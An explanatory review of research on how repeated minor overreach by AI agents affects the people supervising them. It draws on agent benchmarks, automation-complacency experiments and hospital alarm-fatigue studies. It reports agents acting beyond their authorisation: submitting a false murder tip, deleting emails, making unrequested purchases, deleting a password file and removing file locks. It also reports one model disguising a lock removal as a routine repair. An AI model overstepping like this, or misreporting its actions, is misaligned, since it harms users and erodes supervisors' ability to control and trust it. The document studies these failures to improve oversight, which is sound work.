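# How repeated small oversteps by AI agents affect the people who supervise them

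## What minor overreach is and how the quality of supervision is measured

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can edit files, fill in web forms, send messages or spend money as well as write text. The person who gives it a task normally answers for the result and therefore supervises it, by approving some actions in advance, watching it work or reviewing its actions afterwards. Agents sometimes do a little more than the task called for. A single overstep of this kind may hardly matter, but a long run of them might make a supervisor better or worse at noticing oversteps. This matters because the same person also has to catch the serious ones.

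On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The form falsely indicated that the sender might know something about one of the murders listed there. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, where it had been labeled as spam and had not been passed on.

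So the action did almost no harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, covers a group of such cases, including sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites, and describes their real-world impact as "minimal". In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because tips were sorted on arrival. Nobody supervising the agent stopped it, and on a site with a laxer filter the same action could have wasted the time of detectives working on a murder case.

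### Overreach and its neighbours

Overreach is an action by an agent that goes beyond what its user asked for or authorised, whether or not it does harm. Minor overreach is overreach whose effect is small or easy to undo, such as a change to one extra file or an unrequested phone call. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks her agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks the mailbox and finds that the deleted emails were promotions and the archived threads were unimportant, so she has lost only the chance to decide for herself. Zhang and colleagues leave harm out of their definition because delegation depends on the agent staying within the scope it was given,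 and an agent can leave that scope without causing harm.

Overreach is different from a wrong answer. An agent that miscalculates a budget has done its task badly but stayed within it, while one that calculates the budget correctly and then emails it to the finance department without being asked has overreached. A supervisor checks for a wrong answer by inspecting the product, but checking for overreach means inspecting everything the agent could have touched, most of which has nothing to do with the product.

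Overreach also differs from a false alarm, which is a warning about a danger that does not exist. Overreach changes something in the world, often without interrupting anyone, whereas a false alarm only interrupts the supervisor. Research on alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly after hearing many alarms that needed no action, therefore applies to overreach only by analogy.

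A permission prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. An agent that asks whether it may delete the promotions has proposed something outside its task, but the user still decides, and if the user agrees, the deletion is authorised. Seeing many prompts causes approval fatigue, which means people read them less carefully.

The boundary of overreach is unclear because users describe tasks in ordinary language and leave most of the scope unstated. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place the boundary at what the user understood they had delegated, so it depends on the user's expectations as much as on the wording of the request. One of their examples is a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen through Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. He had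 asked for information, though some users would have been pleased with the purchase.

### How often agents overreach

Wang and colleagues drew their examples from two public repositories of AI incidents. Of 695 reported incidents, they coded 261 as boundary violations, 170 in systems that the user directed step by step and 91 in systems that acted more independently. The researchers stress that these counts reflect what journalists and users thought worth reporting, and minor oversteps, such as tidying one folder too many, rarely make the news. The counts therefore cannot give a rate.

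Rates of overreach have to come from experiments. Zhang and colleagues used 44 documented cases of overreach to build 286 tasks in fields from office work to healthcare. For each task they specified the instruction, what counted as completion, and which actions were out of scope. Those actions were technically possible in the software environment, but the task could be completed without them. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, attempted every task, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model and program. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%), and neither did success at the task. Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent finished its job, 1,209 contained overreach, or about one in five.

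The tasks closest to minor overreach were those in which the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. The overreach rate on these tasks was 19.8%, and they accounted for more than a third of all overreach in the study. An evaluation that measured only damage would have missed it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for programming work. An action counts if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changed something or read from a list of sensitive places such as stored keys, so reading an ordinary file without permission does not count. In about 7,500 runs on 500 scenarios, with four agent products, overreach rates ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. One scenario asks the agent to clean up a folder containing some rubbish, some project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a set of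 production passwords. In the paper's illustration, three of the four products deleted the passwords. For the agent, this was the same sort of act as deleting one unwanted note too many, but the file's contents turned a minor overreach into a serious loss.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to get nearer to everyday use. They took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a second model play the user and steer the conversation into one of three situations, with three different models as the agent. In the resulting 900 audits the situation mattered far more than the model:

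| Situation | What counted as overreach | Rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's login details lie in a nearby file | Using them to submit work under the colleague's name | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | Editing, creating or deleting files | 6–31% |
| The file to be changed is locked | Removing the lock or getting round it | 87–94% |

Much of the variation in overreach rates across these studies comes from whether anyone had told the agent its limits. Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file audits with a written project rule against changing read-only files or their permissions. Two of the models stopped overreaching, but the third, Kimi K3, still did so in 13 of 100 audits. Without the rule, an agent could have taken the lock for a fault to repair. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from 76 paired scenarios, overreach rates rose by 11.9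 to 17.2 percentage points. The increase was 2.6 points in a check of one model on the full benchmark, so the larger figures probably apply to situations unusually sensitive to wording.

How often a model overreaches also depends on the program that runs it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% where they did not. This second result is a correlation, and agents that ask may be more cautious in other ways.

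Measurements of overreach also depend on who does the judging. When a person rechecked a sample of verdicts from Lim and Neo's questions-only audits, they confirmed only 55% of the automatic judge's positive verdicts, after weighting. In the disputed cases, the agent had edited comments or documentation while answering, and the reviewer did not think these edits worth counting, although they met the written criteria. In a similar check by Qu and colleagues, human reviewers upheld 76% of the flagged runs, but the errors all came from one badly specified type of scenario. The disagreement in Lim and Neo's audits is more interesting here because a supervisor may dismiss the very edits that a strict benchmark records.

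In one locked-file audit, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that the lock was a deliberate protection, removed it, and presented each step as a routine permissions repair. Lim and Neo note that a user reading the log would have seen a file being fixed. Supervisors don't notice this kind of overreach, so it can't make them more careful.

All three experiments put agents in situations chosen because they invite overstepping, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary tasks. But Zhang and colleagues may have undercounted overreach, because they counted only the actions they had listed beforehand. The experiments do establish that a person who delegates work to current agents every day should expect to meet minor overreach repeatedly, and that its frequency will depend heavily on the tasks and the program.

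### Four ways a supervisor may respond

Repeated minor overreach may make supervisors more watchful, so they check more often, refuse more and give narrower instructions. At the extreme, this becomes micromanagement, and supervision takes up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. Overreach may instead exhaust supervisors, who still intend to check but read less well. Or they may get used to it, so that an extra edit that was irritating in the first week seems normal by the fourth. Psychologists use the term habituation when a response weakens because the same thing keeps appearing without consequence.

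The remaining possibility is that people give up, either on the agent or on checking it. Some will do the work themselves, losing the benefit of the tool but avoiding any further risk from it. Others will keep using the agent and let everything through, so they keep the benefit but no longer watch for the risk.

Older research on automation has terms for parts of this. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review that drew heavily on aviation, defines disuse as neglecting or underusing automation, and misuse as relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or follow it into error. The review identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In the same literature, complacency means checking a system less because it has been working well, and it is one cause of misuse.

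Abandoning the agent is clearly disuse, at least when the agent would have been worth keeping. Abandoning the checking looks like misuse caused by complacency, but a complacent supervisor has seen few failures, while a resigned one has seen many and concluded that checking is not worth the effort. Showing people that the system can fail, which is a remedy for complacency, would therefore teach the resigned supervisor nothing new. Overreach could still cause real complacency if it never does any harm, because people may stop seeing harmless oversteps as failures and count each one as a job well done.

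In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer distinguishes two responses to warning systems. Compliance is acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. People can do one without the other. For example, a nurse may respond to every alarm but still check on patients whose monitor is silent, because it has missed problems before.

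For a person supervising an agent, acting on a warning means stopping to think when the agent asks for permission, and relying on silence means assuming that all is well when it does not ask. Overreach most directly damages reliance on silence, because the agent did not ask when it should have. A sensible supervisor would probably check more often what the agent does between prompts, but treat the prompts much as before. A study that records only the answers to prompts could miss that change.

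### Sensitivity and threshold

Telling the responses apart requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the supervisor stops or reports. The wrongful block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the supervisor refuses. Neither means much alone, since a supervisor who refuses everything, for example, has a perfect catch rate.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, combines the two. It assumes that every action arouses some suspicion in the supervisor. Bad actions arouse more on average than acceptable ones, but the amount follows a bell curve for each kind, and the two curves overlap. The supervisor refuses any action that arouses more suspicion than a certain level, called the threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations.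 It measures how well the supervisor tells bad actions from acceptable ones, regardless of how readily they refuse in general.

Both follow from the observed rates. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful block rate)

threshold = −z(wrongful block rate)

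with the threshold measured upwards from the average suspicion that an acceptable action arouses. Take a supervisor who catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones. The threshold is 1.28, and the sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The table follows this supervisor through three changes, with an invented workload of 1,000 actions of which 20 are bad.

| Supervisor | Catch rate | Wrongful block rate | Threshold | Sensitivity | Bad actions caught (of 20) | Good actions blocked (of 980) |
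|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 1.28 | 2.12 | 16 | 98 |
| More watchful | 90% | 20% | 0.84 | 2.12 | 18 | 196 |
| Used to it | 30% | 0.4% | 2.65 | 2.13 | 6 | 4 |
| Exhausted | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 10 | 98 |

The watchful supervisor has only lowered the threshold for refusing an action. They catch two more bad actions but refuse 98 more good ones, and their ability to tell the two apart is unchanged. (The 2.13 in the next row is due to rounding.) A supervisor who has got used to overreach has raised the threshold and lets 14 of the 20 bad actions pass, but can still tell good actions from bad, so a reminder or a change of instructions might restore the catch rate. An exhausted supervisor has become worse at telling good actions from bad. They refuse as many good actions as at the start but catch fewer bad ones, and telling them to be stricter would mostly produce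 more wrongful refusals.

Real supervisors will not match these rows exactly. Watchfulness can also mean reading more closely, and a supervisor who reached a catch rate of 90% and a wrongful block rate of 10% that way would have raised sensitivity to 2.56. Habituation can lower sensitivity as well as raise the threshold, if people stop reading what they have seen many times before. The table does not cover supervisors who give up. If they approve everything, their catch rate and wrongful block rate are both zero, where the formula is undefined. If they stop using the agent, they make no decisions to score and appear only in usage records.

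The measurement is also limited in practice because it requires someone to know which actions were bad, and in ordinary work nobody knows this for the ones the supervisor missed. Experimenters get around this with planted tests, which are known bad items shown to a supervisor, but people notice if there are too many. With 20 bad actions, an observed catch rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 60% to above 90%. Many studies of supervision report only the catch rate, so a fall from 80% to 50% in those studies could be due to habituation, exhaustion or both.

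### Two routes from the agent to the supervisor

A supervisor can treat overreach as evidence about the agent. The woman with the inbox now knows that her agent deletes things unasked, and a reasonable person in her place would lower the threshold and check the mailbox more often. But she also knows that the deletions did no harm. If the same thing happens twenty times and she never misses an email, she begins to have reason to leave the agent alone. The same events can lower or raise her threshold, depending on whether she focuses on the breach or its outcome.

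Oversteps also create extra work for supervisors. Someone has to find the overstep, judge it and perhaps undo it, and afterwards someone usually tightens the controls. Anthropic responded to its own cases by changing Claude's training (Fortune) and cutting off live web access in internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). An ordinary user who needs the agent online is more likely to add permission prompts, and OpenHands's low overstep rates give some reason to think this works.

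However, each added prompt takes some attention, and most prompts will concern actions that were fine. A supervisor who has learned not to rely on the agent's silence then has more and more requests to answer, and may in time stop taking them seriously, which would undermine the other half of Meyer's distinction, responding to alerts. The likely result is exhaustion, or giving up and approving whatever appears. In practice, supervisors tend to face frequent prompts and harmless oversteps together, because the overreach leads to the prompts. If a tired supervisor misses a bad action after a month of both, the prompts could have worn them down or the harmless oversteps could have made them less watchful. Separating these effects takes an experiment that varies either the prompts or the oversteps while holding the other constant.

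The benchmarks cannot show how repeated oversteps affect human supervisors, because none took part in the runs. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the agents consulted a simulated user, a language model with a nearly fixed script. It answered every question and refused every proposal outside the task, as firmly at the end as at the beginning. The researchers list confirmation fatigue among the things this simulation omits.

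## Programmers checking a coding agent after it has visibly failed

A human supervisor, unlike a scripted one, may check a task more carefully because the agent got the previous one wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether this extra attention lasts. They had 36 people write Python programs with a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes delivered code with a hidden flaw. All of the agent's failures were errors in code that the participants had asked for, so none of them was overreach.

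### Flaws that pass the checks

Most participants rated their Python as intermediate. Every participant did six short tasks, in two rounds of three. For each task, they read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before submitting their work, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

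In every round, one of the agent's three programs was correct. Another failed the checks, for instance by returning nothing, and a comment beside the failed checks explained the problem. The third had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

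This design measures supervision through the silent defects. A failed check tells even an inattentive person that the code is wrong, but a silent defect gives no such signal, so finding it depends on whether people decide to look and how well they do it. Because the researchers planted the defects as tests, they knew exactly what each participant had missed.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 planned tasks produced no result.) The 39% figure slightly understates the catch rate, because it excludes four defects that people recognised but failed to fix. The paper does not report how often participants wrongly suspected or changed correct code (the wrongful block rate), so readers cannot calculate their sensitivity, meaning how well they told defective code from correct code.

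Participants rarely missed a defect because they had done nothing. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. In 40 tasks, participants tested a risk that followed from the requirements, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Five times, the participant had this evidence on screen but did not understand it. In nearly every task, a log of clicks and test runs would have shown the participant actively supervising.

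People were usually confident even when they had missed a defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. Time spent was a better sign of success, averaging 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for missed ones. Skill in Python helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

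### The task after a failure

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people check more closely, and that a single success was enough to end this. If so, an agent's small failures would keep a supervisor alert only as long as the failures continued.

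The evidence for this is thin. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from only six. The researchers used a permutation test, which reshuffles the participants between the groups to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference, and obtained a p-value of 0.046. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
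| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
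| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The six people in the gap group may have done worse because they got harder tasks, not because they were less alert. To account for this, the researchers subtracted each task's average success rate before comparing the groups again, and still found a difference (p = 0.020). But they name only two tasks that appeared in both groups, Equipment and Waitlist, so the correction is based on little direct comparison between the groups on the same tasks.

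With one more success in the gap group, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. For 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.14. The paper's figures also disagree by one defect. Its overall rate for silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round is 40%, or 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13.

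That overall rate is almost the same as the 38.9% for silent defects that came before the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that the average hides the effect of timing, which is possible, but a boost that wears off should return the rate to about 39%, not 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were before, but small numbers and hard tasks seem at least as likely an explanation. The boost is also modest, since 12 of 24 is not reliably different from 14 of 36.

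The baseline is also imperfect, because half of the silent defects classed as coming before a failure were in the second round, after every participant had already encountered a visible failure in the first. The researchers call the carry-over result "suggestive rather than conclusive".

### Finding out what one has missed

A change between the two rounds has better support. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. They had resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in that round (27.8%), and in the next they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%). The share of tasks in which they did any extra checking stayed the same, at 91.7% and then 91.4%. What changed was the quality of the checks:

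| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested a risk that followed from the requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Resolved it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

After adjustment for differences between tasks, the gains in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant, but those in the two earlier steps were not. The strongest evidence is therefore that people got better at understanding what their checks showed. This looks more like a rise in sensitivity than a lower threshold, since supervisors who had only become more suspicious would probably have checked more often.

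Every participant saw their results between rounds, so there is no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing what the experiment was about. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. People at work rarely have reason to suspect a trap, and they rarely get a prompt and accurate report of the problems they missed.

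The results screen also showed people when the checks had let mistakes through, because the finished work got a poor result. A failed check shows that the checks caught a mistake by the agent, which is a reason to keep trusting them. Only the poor result is a reason to stop relying on silence, in Meyer's sense. This could explain why people improved between rounds when the visible failures had done so little within them, although the experiment did not test the idea.

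Programmers supervised better in the second round, but their confidence hardly changed. On silent-defect tasks, it averaged 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

### Operators watching a system that fails at a steady rate

The idea that an automated system's success makes its supervisor less watchful is much older than coding agents. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people perform a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the instruments for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some people, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were much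 worse than the others at detecting its failures.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail of what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. The more reliable system caught 14 of them and the less reliable one caught 9, which left the operator 2 or 7 to find. Operators whose system alternated between these two levels were detecting more than 80% of the failures by the fifth block, and they continued to do so. Detection stayed low among operators whose system had constant reliability. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the operators with constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others.

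The researchers' explanation is complacency. People form a view of the automation when they first use it, and if its behavior stays the same, they stop questioning that view. If its reliability changes, they keep reassessing it. Other explanations fit less well, because the two groups monitored the instruments equally well by hand and did not differ in steering or fuel management. But the effect depends on people having other tasks to do at the same time. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

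The comparison between the two systems with constant reliability is the most relevant to overreach. Operators whose system missed 7 malfunctions in every block did no better than those whose system missed 2. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a real difference. Still, if frequent failure were enough to keep people watchful, operators of the less reliable system should have done better. "Complacent" is also an odd word for operators whose system missed nearly half of the malfunctions.

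The feedback may be part of the explanation. When an operator caught a malfunction, the pointer on the dial jumped back to the centre. When nobody caught it, the computer corrected it after ten seconds, and the green "OK" light stayed on until then. Operators who were not looking therefore had little chance to learn that the system had failed. They did not keep looking, even though they knew from their instructions that it was not fully reliable.

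*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Training people with failures

If people stop checking a system because they never notice it fail, a trainer could expose them to failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, a computer aid raised an alarm, named the cause and suggested a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure the students knew about the misses.

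In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then did not report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students without the training had apparently learned about as much from one real miss as the others had from the training. The analysis included only 23 students, but the difference on the first miss is still large.

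On the last fault of the test, the aid did raise the alarm but named the wrong cause. About three quarters of the students accepted its diagnosis, with almost equal numbers from the two groups. Training with missed faults had made students look at the instruments more often while the aid was silent, but it had not made them check what the aid told them. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, in which students who trained with wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the instruments more closely while the aid was silent.

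One experiment found similar limits over a longer interval. In it, 45 people trained on a process-control simulation and were tested a week later. Those whose training had included missed faults were still very prone to error when the system made a wrong diagnosis.

People can, however, keep checking for a type of failure they have already seen. In another experiment with the life-support simulation, the aid gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start, followed by either 5 or 20 correct ones, while the others received only correct ones. Then the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the other 44. Among those who received 20 correct diagnoses, the students who had seen the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm each one, and the others checked 92.0%. This difference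 showed no sign of fading over two hours. The students who had seen the early failure partly regained their trust in the aid but continued to check its diagnoses.

That result fits poorly with the one for programmers, for whom one correct task seemed to cancel the effect of a failure. The difference may come partly from the tasks. After their training, the students knew exactly which readings would confirm a diagnosis, so they could stay careful by repeating a known routine, whereas programmers had to work out what might be wrong with each new piece of code. The programmers' result also rests on far fewer people, so if the two results conflict, the larger experiment deserves more weight.

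People can do routine checks without taking in the results. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at.

### When the failure is an unrequested action

These experiments give some reason to think that small failures can keep a supervisor alert, as long as the supervisor notices them and their rate does not settle into a pattern. The rate of overreach could stay irregular, since it depends so much on the situation, but supervisors often don't notice the overreach itself. A supervisor who only tests the code is in the same position as the operator with the green light, because the tests do not show what else the agent has accessed or changed.

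People who notice an overstep may still not count it as a failure. In the experiments, a missed fault or a wrong balance was a failure by a standard everyone had accepted in advance. No such standard exists for an unrequested edit to a comment, and a user who finds the edit harmless may be as reassured by it as by a correctly completed task.

The woman whose agent tidied her inbox had reasons both to check it more and to leave it alone, and this research gives some support for each reaction. In the mathematical model of AI-assisted work in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), people check less when they believe errors are rarer, so frequent overreach should lead them to check more. But the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also said they checked less when little was at stake, and one participant in the experiment gave this as the reason for not trying harder.

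The training experiments also suggest that alertness may be limited to the type of failure that caused it. If so, programmers who have caught an agent writing bad code will read its code more carefully but may not check more often what else it has done. Experience with minor overreach would be more relevant because it directs attention to the agent's actions, though it is less clear whether it would prepare someone for serious overreach. A supervisor who has caught stray deletions in a notes folder could easily learn to check only that folder and miss a deleted password file.

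How long the alertness lasts also matters. Suppose that oversteps came at random in about one task in five, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, that the supervisor noticed all of them, and that each one sharpened attention for the next task only. A serious overstep would then usually come in a task that didn't follow another overstep, when the supervisor was less alert. If the effect lasted as it did for the students with the life-support system, an occasional overstep might be enough to keep the supervisor alert. Researchers could help settle this by adapting Dissanayake and colleagues' design. They would replace the visible failure with an extra file edit and the silent defect with a more damaging extra edit, and count how often people object to actions that were within the task.

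## Hospital staff and alarms that need no action

Supervisors may pay closer attention for a while after a visible failure, but they could stop looking after many small events that need no response. Hospitals are a good place to study this because bedside monitors interrupt staff all day, usually when no action is needed. A monitor tracks signs such as heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit or a sensor loses its signal.

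In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. In the two larger departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. A typical monitor there produced about 15 alarms a day about the patient's condition and 80 to 90 about technical faults such as a loose electrode.

The Swedish researchers could not tell how many of these alarms mattered. Other researchers have checked alarms one by one, and *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine and colleagues, 2016) collects their results. The share of alarms that called for special attention or treatment ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. On the only children's ward for which the review gives a figure, the share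 was 1%.

Hospital researchers blame such numbers for alarm fatigue, although *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a literature review, found no generally accepted definition of the term. Some studies measure how fast staff respond to alarms, while others measure how often they respond or how they say they feel. These measures do not always agree.

### Nurses on camera

Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues filmed nurses to find out whether useless alarms slowed them down. Their study, published in 2015, covered 20 children on general wards and 20 in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and recorded 210 hours of video in total. Several cameras filmed the patient, the monitor and the nurse's response at the same time. The team promised the nurses that their managers would not see the videos.

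According to ECRI's *How the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia Used Video to Better Understand Alarm Fatigue* (2015), the researchers counted an alarm as true if the monitor had read the patient correctly and the child needed treatment or a consultation, whether or not anyone provided it. They counted every other alarm as false, including accurate ones that called for no action.

Paine and colleagues put the total at 5,070 alarms, or about 24 an hour for each patient. Only 13% of the alarms in intensive care and 1% of those on the wards were actionable. (ECRI gives a total of 4,962, with almost the same proportions.) Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The relationship was statistically significant both in intensive care (p < 0.001) and on the wards (p = 0.009).

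Bonafide's team thought alarm fatigue was the likely cause but said firm conclusions would need more advanced studies. Nurses whose patients set off many alarms may respond more slowly because they are busier, or because they know a child's sensor keeps slipping, in which case a slow response is good judgement. Nearly all the alarms were false, so most of the delays were in answering alarms that needed no response, and the result does not show that nurses became slower to reach a child in danger.

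The group's larger follow-up, published in 2017, gives more reason for doubt. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

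Nurses became about 15% slower at responding to alarms with each hour of their shift, and those with less than a year's experience were faster than the rest. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to alarms may matter more than exposure in the preceding two hours. That would fit habituation over months or years, but new nurses may also respond faster because they are less sure which alarms can wait.

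Nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond according to the hospital's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, or 10.4 minutes according to HealthExec. For actionable alarms, the average was under a minute. Bonafide took this to mean that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. In signal detection terms, they had a high threshold for hurrying but also high sensitivity. Fifty alarms is a small number, though, and the type of alarm helped the nurses somewhat, since they responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.

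Staff in the Swedish emergency departments also put severe alarms first, confirming them in a median of 11 seconds, against 132 seconds for milder ones. About 128 extra alarms an hour added one second to the median for severe alarms, while only about five added a second for milder ones. Even so, one nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf".

In another study from Paine and colleagues' review, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. They found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms. On that ward, at least, the total number of alarms seems to have affected response time more than how many were false.

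### Too many reminders, or the same one too often

Clinicians also receive written alerts from patient-record software, and they dismiss most of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The first is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time to sort and miss the useful alerts among the useless ones. The second is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A clinic could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, but retiring old alerts or changing how they look would do more against desensitisation.

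The data came from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as a vaccination or a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. If overload made clinicians accept fewer alerts, acceptance should have been lower among those with more work, more complicated patients, more alerts per visit or more repeats of an alert for the same patient. If desensitisation was the cause, acceptance of a new alert should have started high and then declined.

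The results for reminders mostly supported the overload explanation. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders, which was for flu vaccination in people over 65. Many people in that group had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

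The results for drug warnings were inconclusive because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. The share of warnings that were repeats had a similar association with acceptance, but the association was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. None of the six new alerts tested for desensitisation was a drug warning.

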